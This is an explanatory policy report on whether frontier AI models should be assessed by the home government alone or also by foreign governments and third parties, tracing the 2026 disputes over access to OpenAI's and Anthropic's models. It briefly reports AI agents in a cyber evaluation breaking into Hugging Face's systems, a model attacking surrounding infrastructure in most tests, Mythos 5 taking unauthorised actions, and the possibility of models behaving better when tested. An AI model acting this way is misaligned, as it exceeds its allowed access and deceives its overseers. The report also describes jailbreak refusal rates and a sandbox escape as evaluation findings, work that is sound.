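# Who should assess the risks of frontier AI models: the home government alone, or foreign governments and third parties too

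## What a frontier model risk assessment is and who can take part in it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Companies subject to United States law, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build most of them, and people in nearly every country use them. A risk assessment of such a model is the process of finding out what harm it could do, how well its safeguards hold, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers do most of this work. Since 2023, government institutes and independent evaluators have done a growing share, mostly because developers let them and seldom because a law requires it.

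People disagree about who should belong to that group. The developer's home jurisdiction, the country whose law governs the developer, is usually best placed to get access to an unreleased model, but the model can cause harm in any country. Attackers using AI recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department in separate incidents, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

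### What assessors look for

Assessors want to know what the model can do, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and what it does without being asked. Offensive cyber capability, the ability to break into computer systems, illustrates all three.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is the company's account of how it prepared its model GPT-6 Astra for release. OpenAI measures capability against thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its own rulebook for severe risks. A model reaches the Critical level for cyber if it meets either of two conditions:

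- It can find unknown flaws and write working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems with no human help.
- It can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against well-defended targets when a person gives it only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. The perfect score may only reflect answers in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and exploited two flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. In tests led by human experts, it also escaped a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

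How dangerous that is depends on how easily an attacker can use it. OpenAI therefore tested Astra's refusals against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests in this set, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one request in twelve still got past the model itself, and stopping those was left to other safeguards, such as separate classifiers that screen for misuse.

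A model can also do harm without a malicious user. Earlier in 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is somewhat less reassuring if models can recognise a test and behave better during it. British government researchers are studying that possibility, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

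### From the first test to monitoring after release

Assessment follows a rough order, though the stages overlap considerably. Developers test first, starting before they are considering release. For Astra, OpenAI ran an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of the model. The evaluation checked whether the model behaved as intended.

Outside evaluators then test the model, if the developer allows it. Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its general release, often with some safeguards off. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that the safeguards on a released model can hide how capable it is. Outside evaluators often have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's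 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An outside test can add information even when it supports the developer's findings. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports the results of giving Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same tasks. In its FrontierCyber suite, where a model searches for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved a challenge in the top grade, "Elite". These results give at least a hint of where Astra's ability stops, which OpenAI's perfect benchmark score could not show.

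Someone then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which test scores alone can't determine. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a non-profit evaluator's comparison of developers' policies, lists what the policies share: capability thresholds that call for new protections, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model and let whoever holds them run it), limits on how people may use the model, and conditions for halting deployment. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI make a similar commitment to keep "systemic" risks acceptable, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In both cases the developer writes the framework and applies it. Two assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable, because a hospital network abroad bears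 risks that a company in San Francisco does not.

Developers rarely make a plain yes-or-no decision about release, and may delay a model or restrict access to it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It then judged the safeguards good enough, but at first limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world.

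Monitoring is the last stage and has no fixed end. OpenAI runs classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorised. The safety chapter of the EU code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), likewise treats evaluation as continuing throughout the model's life, including continuous checks on whether the protections still work.

Outsiders also keep testing. On 1 December 2026, three months after OpenAI judged Astra fit for release, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model must break through step by step, and AISI spent five months building it. With their cyber safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had predicted that no model released in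 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

AISI calls the result a floor on what the models can do. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error started the models deeper inside the network than AISI intended, though without login credentials. The range also had no human defenders. The test is therefore good evidence about what these models can do once inside a network, but weak evidence about whether they could get into a defended one.

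### The kinds of assessor

The developer knows its model best and has the most to gain from a favourable assessment. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) see the speed and commercial pressure of the work as a source of blind spots, even if developers have good intentions.

The home government for most frontier models is the United States, which assesses them through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests models before and after release under voluntary agreements with developers, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, and has a budget of $10 million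 a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

AISI is the most active foreign government assessor of American models. It is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It has no regulatory power, and it too works by voluntary agreement. Its researchers do not learn how developers train their top models. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes.

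Which government is "home" and which is "foreign" depends on whose model is being assessed. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the US was the foreign government. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes assessing what it calls adversary systems. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission, because Z.ai had released the model's weights for anyone to download. The dispute over access is therefore mainly about closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer.

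A third party is an assessor that is neither the developer nor a government, such as METR, Apollo Research or Irregular. Third parties can check the soundness of the developer's tests, bring their own methods, or provide extra staff. The Associated Press noted that developers can also limit third parties' access or stop using them. The remaining kind of assessor, an international body, is mostly a proposal. National institutes have had a network since 2024, but it is not a single body with its own mandate to assess models. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he hopes for a global agreement on AI and will put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 next year.

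### Five ways for an outsider to take part

"Including foreign governments" can mean telling them about a risk, sharing results with them, using tests they supply, letting them run tests, or giving them a say in whether a model is released. People arguing about it will quickly misunderstand each other if one means running tests and the other takes it to mean a say in release.

The easiest way to involve foreign governments and third parties is to tell them what an assessment found. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that attackers could compromise a portion of British businesses' networks. Engadget reported that it advised taking old systems offline and treating any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Any government can act on a warning like that, but it cannot check whether the warning is right.

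Seeing the results of an assessment would let an outside party check a little of it. Results can include scores, methods and records of what the model did. Some of that detail would help an attacker, so whoever holds the results has to choose who sees them. AISI informs allied governments as well as its own, but it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. A foreign government is therefore included only if the holder trusts it. Mutual recognition is a more formal arrangement, in which one country agrees to accept another's test results instead of repeating the tests. The general public gets less detail. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that signatories of the EU code publish summaries of their risk assessments.

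An outsider can also design a test and let someone else run it. AISI already releases free evaluation tools, such as Inspect, for other researchers to use. A country worried about the control software in its power grid could give CAISI a simulated copy and ask only for the model's score, without ever having access to the model. But it would have to show a foreign government where its grid is weak, and it would have to take the score on trust.

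Testers need access to the model, though how much of it they may see varies widely. A developer can give two governments access to the same model. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let both CAISI and AISI test their models before release. Such arrangements also depend on whether the home government tolerates them. In September 2026 the White House wanted American review to come before AISI's tests of new OpenAI and Anthropic models, as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). It had dropped the demand by mid-October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

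A testing right is the right to examine a model, while a release veto is the power to stop its release. AISI has neither in law. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that Britain's AI minister declined in August 2026 to rule out legislation on pre-deployment testing, but such a law could create a testing right without a veto. A government might claim a veto only over release in its own market, as it can with a medicine, or over release everywhere. The wider veto gives a state control over a company that its law does not govern, and is much harder to defend.

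### Access for testing and access for defence

A bank or a ministry may want to use a frontier model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before an attacker exploits them, which has little to do with assessing the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, notes that the same capability that helps an attacker exploit a weakness also helps a defender patch it.

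Developers give both testers and defenders access to a powerful model that few others can use, but the two groups do different work with it. A tester typically runs simulations for a limited time, preferably with safeguards off, to produce a finding about the model. AISI, for example, ran Zero Energy with the internet disconnected. A defender uses the model to repair real systems for as long as the software keeps changing, and may learn very little about how dangerous the model would be if someone else used it.

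OpenAI keeps a separate channel for defenders, Daybreak Blue, which it planned to widen after the first small group of testers. But some of the capability results OpenAI published for Astra came from the model with Daybreak Blue access, not the default version, so a defender in that programme has a model close to the one the capability testers used.

The disputes of 2026 over Anthropic's Mythos models mixed risk assessment with access for defence. A government that gets a model to defend its systems is not necessarily taking part in the risk assessment, and testing a model does not by itself patch hospital servers. The security concerns also differ, because giving access to every bank and utility with something to defend involves far more people than giving it to one team of testers in one building.

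### Four positions

Some people think the developer's home government should do the outside assessment alone, and other countries should rely on its findings. Others think that other governments, or at least allies with capable institutes, should assess the model too, because their citizens also bear the risk. A third group wants independent evaluators to do the assessment, either alongside governments or instead of them. The most ambitious proposal is a joint international assessment that includes rival states such as the United States and China.

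They disagree about whether a second assessor finds what the first one misses, whether outsiders can test a model without spreading its capabilities, and who has the legal power, money and staff to bring outsiders in.

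## How foreign governments gained and lost access in 2026

The access disputes began with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. Over the following months, foreign governments gained access to Anthropic's strongest models, lost it, and regained part of it. Anthropic and the US government each made some of these decisions, and outsiders often could not tell who had made which. Much of the reporting relies on anonymous officials.

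### April and May: Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. The programme launched with eleven large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and forty more that run critical infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The US National Security Agency also had the model, and Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the agency use it in cyber operations against adversaries, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House.

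Anthropic chose which governments could test Mythos Preview. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons* says more loosely that a limited number of countries, including Britain, could test the model at first. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, and by 15 April ministers were citing its tests in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026).

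The European Union fared much worse. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a briefing by the law firm CMS that relies on Politico's reporting, the EU had little part in early discussions about Mythos, and it was unclear whether the European Commission's AI Office had access. Germany was among the countries that asked for the model from April onwards. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, get access. A parliamentary committee also invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice, according to *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*, from the French technology site Clubic.

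According to The Next Web, an unnamed official told The Wall Street Journal in late April that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Glasswing from roughly 50 organisations to 120. The official feared misuse, and also thought Anthropic had too little computing power to add users without slowing down the federal government's own access. By early June, Glasswing had roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. The White House's public opposition didn't stop Anthropic from adding foreign organisations that spring, though the White House may have dropped its objection in private.

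On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defensive security work, and offered it to thousands of vetted defenders. It was weaker than Mythos at finding flaws, but a foreign bank or hospital had a better chance of getting it.

In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that let CAISI test their models before release. This gave the home government regular access to more of the industry's unreleased models, though companies still granted it voluntarily. Microsoft announced a parallel agreement with AISI, so British testing was growing too.

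Anthropic made its first offer to the EU at about the same time, proposing to give ENISA access. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, dates the offer to late May, while Chatham House dates it to early June. The two sides then spent months negotiating what kind of access ENISA would have and how much.

### June: eighteen days of export controls

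On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to voluntarily submit their models for safety testing 30 days before general release. The administration had reportedly cut the period from 90 days after lobbying.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched two models. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos 5 and limited it to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). AISI again had early access to both. A British minister told the House of Lords that few other organisations had been able to use Mythos and Fable before their launch, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

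By the time the minister said this, on 16 June, nobody outside Anthropic could use either model. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had sent Anthropic an export control directive. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes it as telling the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign ...", inside or outside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The administration cited a jailbreak that adversaries might use. Anthropic published a statement about the order, and a US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

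CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic chose to turn both models off for every customer, Americans included, to be sure of complying. Complying without a general shutdown would have meant checking users' nationality. A company that sells access over the internet usually knows a customer's email address and payment details, but neither shows citizenship, and a single American corporate account may serve employees of many nationalities. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to consider whether they needed controls to establish the nationality of their AI users.

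The directive ended foreign governments' access to the model for both testing and defence. As quoted, its wording covers a government scientist in London just as it covers an anonymous user anywhere else. Hospitals and power companies that had joined Glasswing days earlier lost the model, as did the EU, which had only just been offered it. The European Commission responded that security was a shared concern and that the measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report.

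### The G7 talks and the end of the ban

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised the ban with American officials, mainly Lutnick. They discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, three unnamed diplomatic sources told Reuters (published in The Straits Times as *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*). One of the sources said the partners could be countries or companies. A White House official said only that the president's team had an open line of communication with allies.

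Reuters described the plan's purpose as letting G7 countries build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. A country could have joined on those terms without having any part in assessing a model before release.

The "trusted partners" scheme was still under discussion when the summit ended. In a joint statement on 17 June, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI. They also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

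The talks do not seem to have produced an agreed scheme. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, quotes a senior official of the United Arab Emirates who was still asking in early July for "trusted partners" to have a role in controlling these models, instead of having rules imposed on them. It also describes an EU delegation in the United States working out how often a future technology dialogue should meet and who should attend. It is unlikely that any scheme was in force in September, since Britain would have been an obvious member and did not receive Anthropic's next Mythos model.

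The ban ended in two steps, and the G7 had no visible part in either. On 26 June Anthropic said the US government had allowed it to release Mythos 5 to a select group of trusted companies and agencies, all of them American. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the restrictions in a second letter, 18 days after the first. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

Access to Mythos 5 remained "in limbo" for many foreign institutions, according to the Bloomberg report. Anthropic said it was working with the government to bring in international partners, which suggests that Washington now had a say in the Glasswing list that it had lacked in the spring. The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again, Ya Libnan notes.

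The administration had apparently become willing to intervene in releases generally, model by model. In late June OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. This makes it less likely that the directive had more to do with Anthropic than with foreigners, although the company was in a legal battle with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk earlier in the year.

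### September: Britain misses a model and the EU gets an older one

In August, Britain's Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest models would affect the country, according to Minval Politika's summary of Financial Times reporting. AISI was still working with Anthropic's models at the time, and published findings about Mythos 5 taking actions that its testers had not authorized.

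On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations only. AISI did not get it before the launch. According to the Financial Times, as cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute at that stage, and comparable American bodies did get access.

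AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter, in which he also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. According to Mint, de Zoete argued that the institute could still test models that represent a jump in capability for the whole industry.

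Anthropic's reasons for holding the model back are much less certain. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked it to, according to an unnamed government source who spoke to the Financial Times, but they had no confirmation. Anthropic gave no public reason. It said, as it had in July, that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. This is consistent with a government request, but also with Anthropic acting on its own because it had switched off its most advanced models in June and did not want to risk having to do so again.

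On 10 September, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, five months after the first Mythos announcement and three months after Mythos 5 came out. He spoke on the record and was named, so this is better sourced than most reports from that month. He also said that ENISA would not get the newer version, Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after the model's launch on 3 September, Clubic reports. Astra was the first model OpenAI classed as Critical for cybersecurity, so a model's danger alone can't explain why ENISA waited so much longer for Mythos. The June ban and negotiations over scope explain some of the delay. EU rules on the systemic risks of general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August, and the Commission had said it would request access to models if necessary, but it has not said whether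 that pressure helped.

### The White House request

After the Mythos 5.1 report, The Next Web suggested waiting for the next launch to see whether Anthropic had made a single exception or adopted a policy. That launch came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, as The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* notes. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan. OpenAI and Anthropic would not comment, and the White House did not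 reply to questions. The request was fairly likely real, since three unnamed people, including one American and one British official, supported the report. They did not say how the companies received the request or whether refusing would have had consequences for them.

The senior official said the administration had followed this policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is a little hard to reconcile with AISI's record, since the institute had Fable 5 before its June release and Astra before its September release. Both cases could still fit the policy if American testers went first each time and left the British institute enough time before the launch.

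On paper, the request only set an order, with the United States first and its partners afterwards. The number of days matters a great deal because if a company launches a model as soon as the American review ends, a partner that has to wait its turn gets no pre-deployment testing. It can still test the model later, but any flaw it finds will already be in the released version.

It is also unclear how much access AISI lost. ITPro treated the September launches as a second setback for the institute within a month, but noted that neither company had confirmed it. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, British ministers never said that AISI had lost access more widely. Mythos 5.1 is the only model that a named official has acknowledged AISI did not receive.

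### October to December: the request withdrawn

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its policy and that developers could again give AISI early access without trouble from Washington. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, according to the Telegraph report as cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Straits Times noted that Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters.

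Narayan said publicly the next day that the government had worked with Washington and the developers for several weeks to "retain" AISI's access to the most powerful models before their release. The talks had taken place partly at the UN General Assembly in New York and partly at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Narayan said AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

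This is good evidence that AISI had not been shut out, but weaker evidence that the reversal had worked, because the September request reportedly went to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan's one named example came from Google. AISI's Zero Energy results, released on 1 December, are better evidence. AISI could run those tests, with the models' cyber safeguards off, only because OpenAI cooperated. No comparable results have appeared for Mythos 5.1.

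The American side of the arrangement also kept changing. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, again unnamed, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* carries the story in Spanish. The centre had no permanent head. It had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August Congress had begun to ask why the centre no longer published its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. Foreign governments that couldn't test a model themselves therefore also had fewer American test results to read.

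Foreign governments had some influence. The EU kept asking until ENISA got a model, and British lobbying probably helped to end the September request. But no foreign government obtained a closed American model in 2026 that its developer or Washington wanted to withhold. AISI's access in April depended on Anthropic's goodwill, and by June that was no longer enough, because the US government could overrule the company at short notice. Washington lifted the June ban after 18 days, and reports of the September request and of its reversal are 17 days apart. A serious evaluation such as Zero Energy can take much longer than that to prepare. Narayan said he was confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but when Bloomberg pressed him on whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of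 any outcome".

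## The case for leaving assessment to the home government

Stan reported that a senior US official, speaking to Politico, defended the September request with the words "Because they're American companies". That is a weak reason by itself, since European regulators examine American medicines before Europeans can buy them. But the official also said that the White House wanted US systems to be secure before partners received the models. The case is stronger with the further reasons given in an executive order, a letter from the Commerce Secretary and remarks by the president.

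The home government has power over the developer and answers to voters for how it uses that power. It also has critical systems to protect and holds secrets that some tests depend on. Extra reviews could cause it to lose its lead over rivals, and it has reason to doubt foreign reviewers' motives.

### Home only and home first

"Home only" means that the US government alone assesses American models and shares at most its conclusions with other countries. "Home first" means that the US government tests these models first and partners test them later, possibly still before release.

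The June export controls came close to leaving assessment to the home government alone. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving Mythos or Fable to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Two weeks later he exempted a list of trusted organisations from the rule for Mythos 5, including their foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A British engineer at an American company on the list could then use the model, but Anthropic still needed a licence to give it to a British engineer working for the British government.

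The September request was home first, because the official spoke of reviewing models before sharing them with partners. The voluntary scheme in the June executive order is similar. RUSI describes it as a preview for the US government ahead of any "trusted partner". The official said home first was the policy for every new frontier model, but any such policy was recent. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government first asked a developer to restrict a model before launch in June, when the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

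A government that is first to assess a model can end up being the only one to do so, without anyone deciding that it should. Anthropic promised wider access to Mythos 5.1 but set no date, and Butcher (2026) simply called the September policy a ban in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

### Power over the developer

An assessment does little good if nobody can act on it. If AISI finds that a model is dangerous, it can tell the developer and warn ministers, but the US government can do much more. In his June letter Lutnick threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), and the company switched off both models the same day, sooner than any foreign government could have made it do so.

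Supporters of home-government assessment can also argue that people with power over AI models should answer to voters. If American officials approve a model and it then helps someone shut down a hospital in Ohio, Americans can vote out the government that appointed those officials, but they can't vote out a British institute. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", which is a cruder version of this view.

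The power is real, but its legal basis is doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) that the Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that authority in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive. The letter also restricted only who could use the models. It did not require Anthropic to have them tested, and testing under the executive order is voluntary.

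Accountability to voters also has gaps. A patient in Manchester bears some of the risk but has no vote in the United States, and the British government said in answer to the September request that these risks "do not stop at national borders". Even American voters can't see much, because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified process to decide which models the order covers, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*.

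More importantly, a government can act on someone else's finding, as the US did with the June ban. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. The warning that led to the ban came from a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it to officials, according to Reddie. Anthropic disputes how serious the problem was, but the government acted on an outsider's finding just as effectively as it could have on one of its own, and it could have acted equally well on a finding from AISI.

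### Securing American systems first

When a model finds a software flaw, anyone else who gets the model before the flaw is fixed may find the same flaw and exploit it. A government with a great deal to lose therefore has reason to search its own systems before others can.

The June order follows this logic. It directs agencies to prioritize defending national security, military and civilian federal systems, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the order also has the Treasury set up a clearinghouse with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

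The work is large enough for a head start to matter. Some organisations in Anthropic's early-access programme reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic has not published how severe the flaws were or how many have been fixed. It expects verifying flaws to increasingly be the bottleneck, because people who know the system still have to check each flaw and approve the repair.

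However, most of the software in American government offices is also used in other countries, where ministries and hospitals run the same operating systems, browsers and network equipment. Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a common router. If the manufacturer publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out the flaw, which endangers anyone who patches late. If the government keeps the patch to itself for a while, every other user remains exposed, including American companies. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that in October AI helped to find two critical flaws in common technology, and that states and businesses worldwide rushed to patch them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations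 to deal with flaws within hours, not days.

Partners also can't wait long because downloadable models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on these tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap holds for the next generation, defenders have perhaps half a year before attackers can download a comparable model. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited three months for Mythos 5, which would be about half of that time.

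The argument also has more to do with defence than with testing. A tester who runs a model against a fictional company learns how dangerous the model is, but not where the Pentagon's network is weak. However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in AISI's Zero Energy test the models devised new techniques against the kind of Windows systems that real organisations use. A detailed record of such a run could help someone attack real networks, including American ones. This is a good reason to restrict the record until defenders have had time to respond, but not to stop an ally from running the test.

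### Secrets that some tests depend on

Some of the most important questions about a model are hard to answer in public. To judge whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, an assessor has to know what works, and that knowledge would be dangerous if it leaked. An intelligence agency might want to know whether a model can find a software flaw that the agency secretly exploits, but it can't ask a foreign institute to check without revealing the flaw.

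The US government has arranged for some of its testing of AI models to be classified. The executive order provides for classified benchmarks run by the NSA, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports. Few foreign officials could take part in such tests, and independent evaluators could do so only if their staff had security clearances.

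This is a strong argument for keeping certain tests secret, but not for denying a foreign government access to the model, since it could run its own tests without seeing the NSA's. Secrecy also has a drawback, as RUSI points out, because outsiders can't tell why a model met a classified threshold for review or whether the government applied it consistently.

Partners also have knowledge of their own. The NCSC, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the security design of Zero Energy. That is evidence that the British have useful expertise, but not that they know of threats the NSA has missed. The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November is a better example. The attackers used AI, and five days later many benefit claimants still couldn't use the department's online services, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin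 en gelişmiş siber testini*. British investigators presumably hold the technical traces of that attack, and the United States will have them only if Britain shares them. American officials could learn something new about their own companies' models from a test based on those traces.

### Time lost in a race

On 21 May Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft of the executive order. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". The White House worried that the order could harm American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The revised order then cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

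If Trump thought a 60-day American review was too risky, adding a month of British review and another of European review looks reckless. A developer that waits while a Chinese competitor releases loses customers, and the United States may lose some of its advantage. But Trump was objecting to a review by his own government, so the argument from speed also counts against assessment by the home government.

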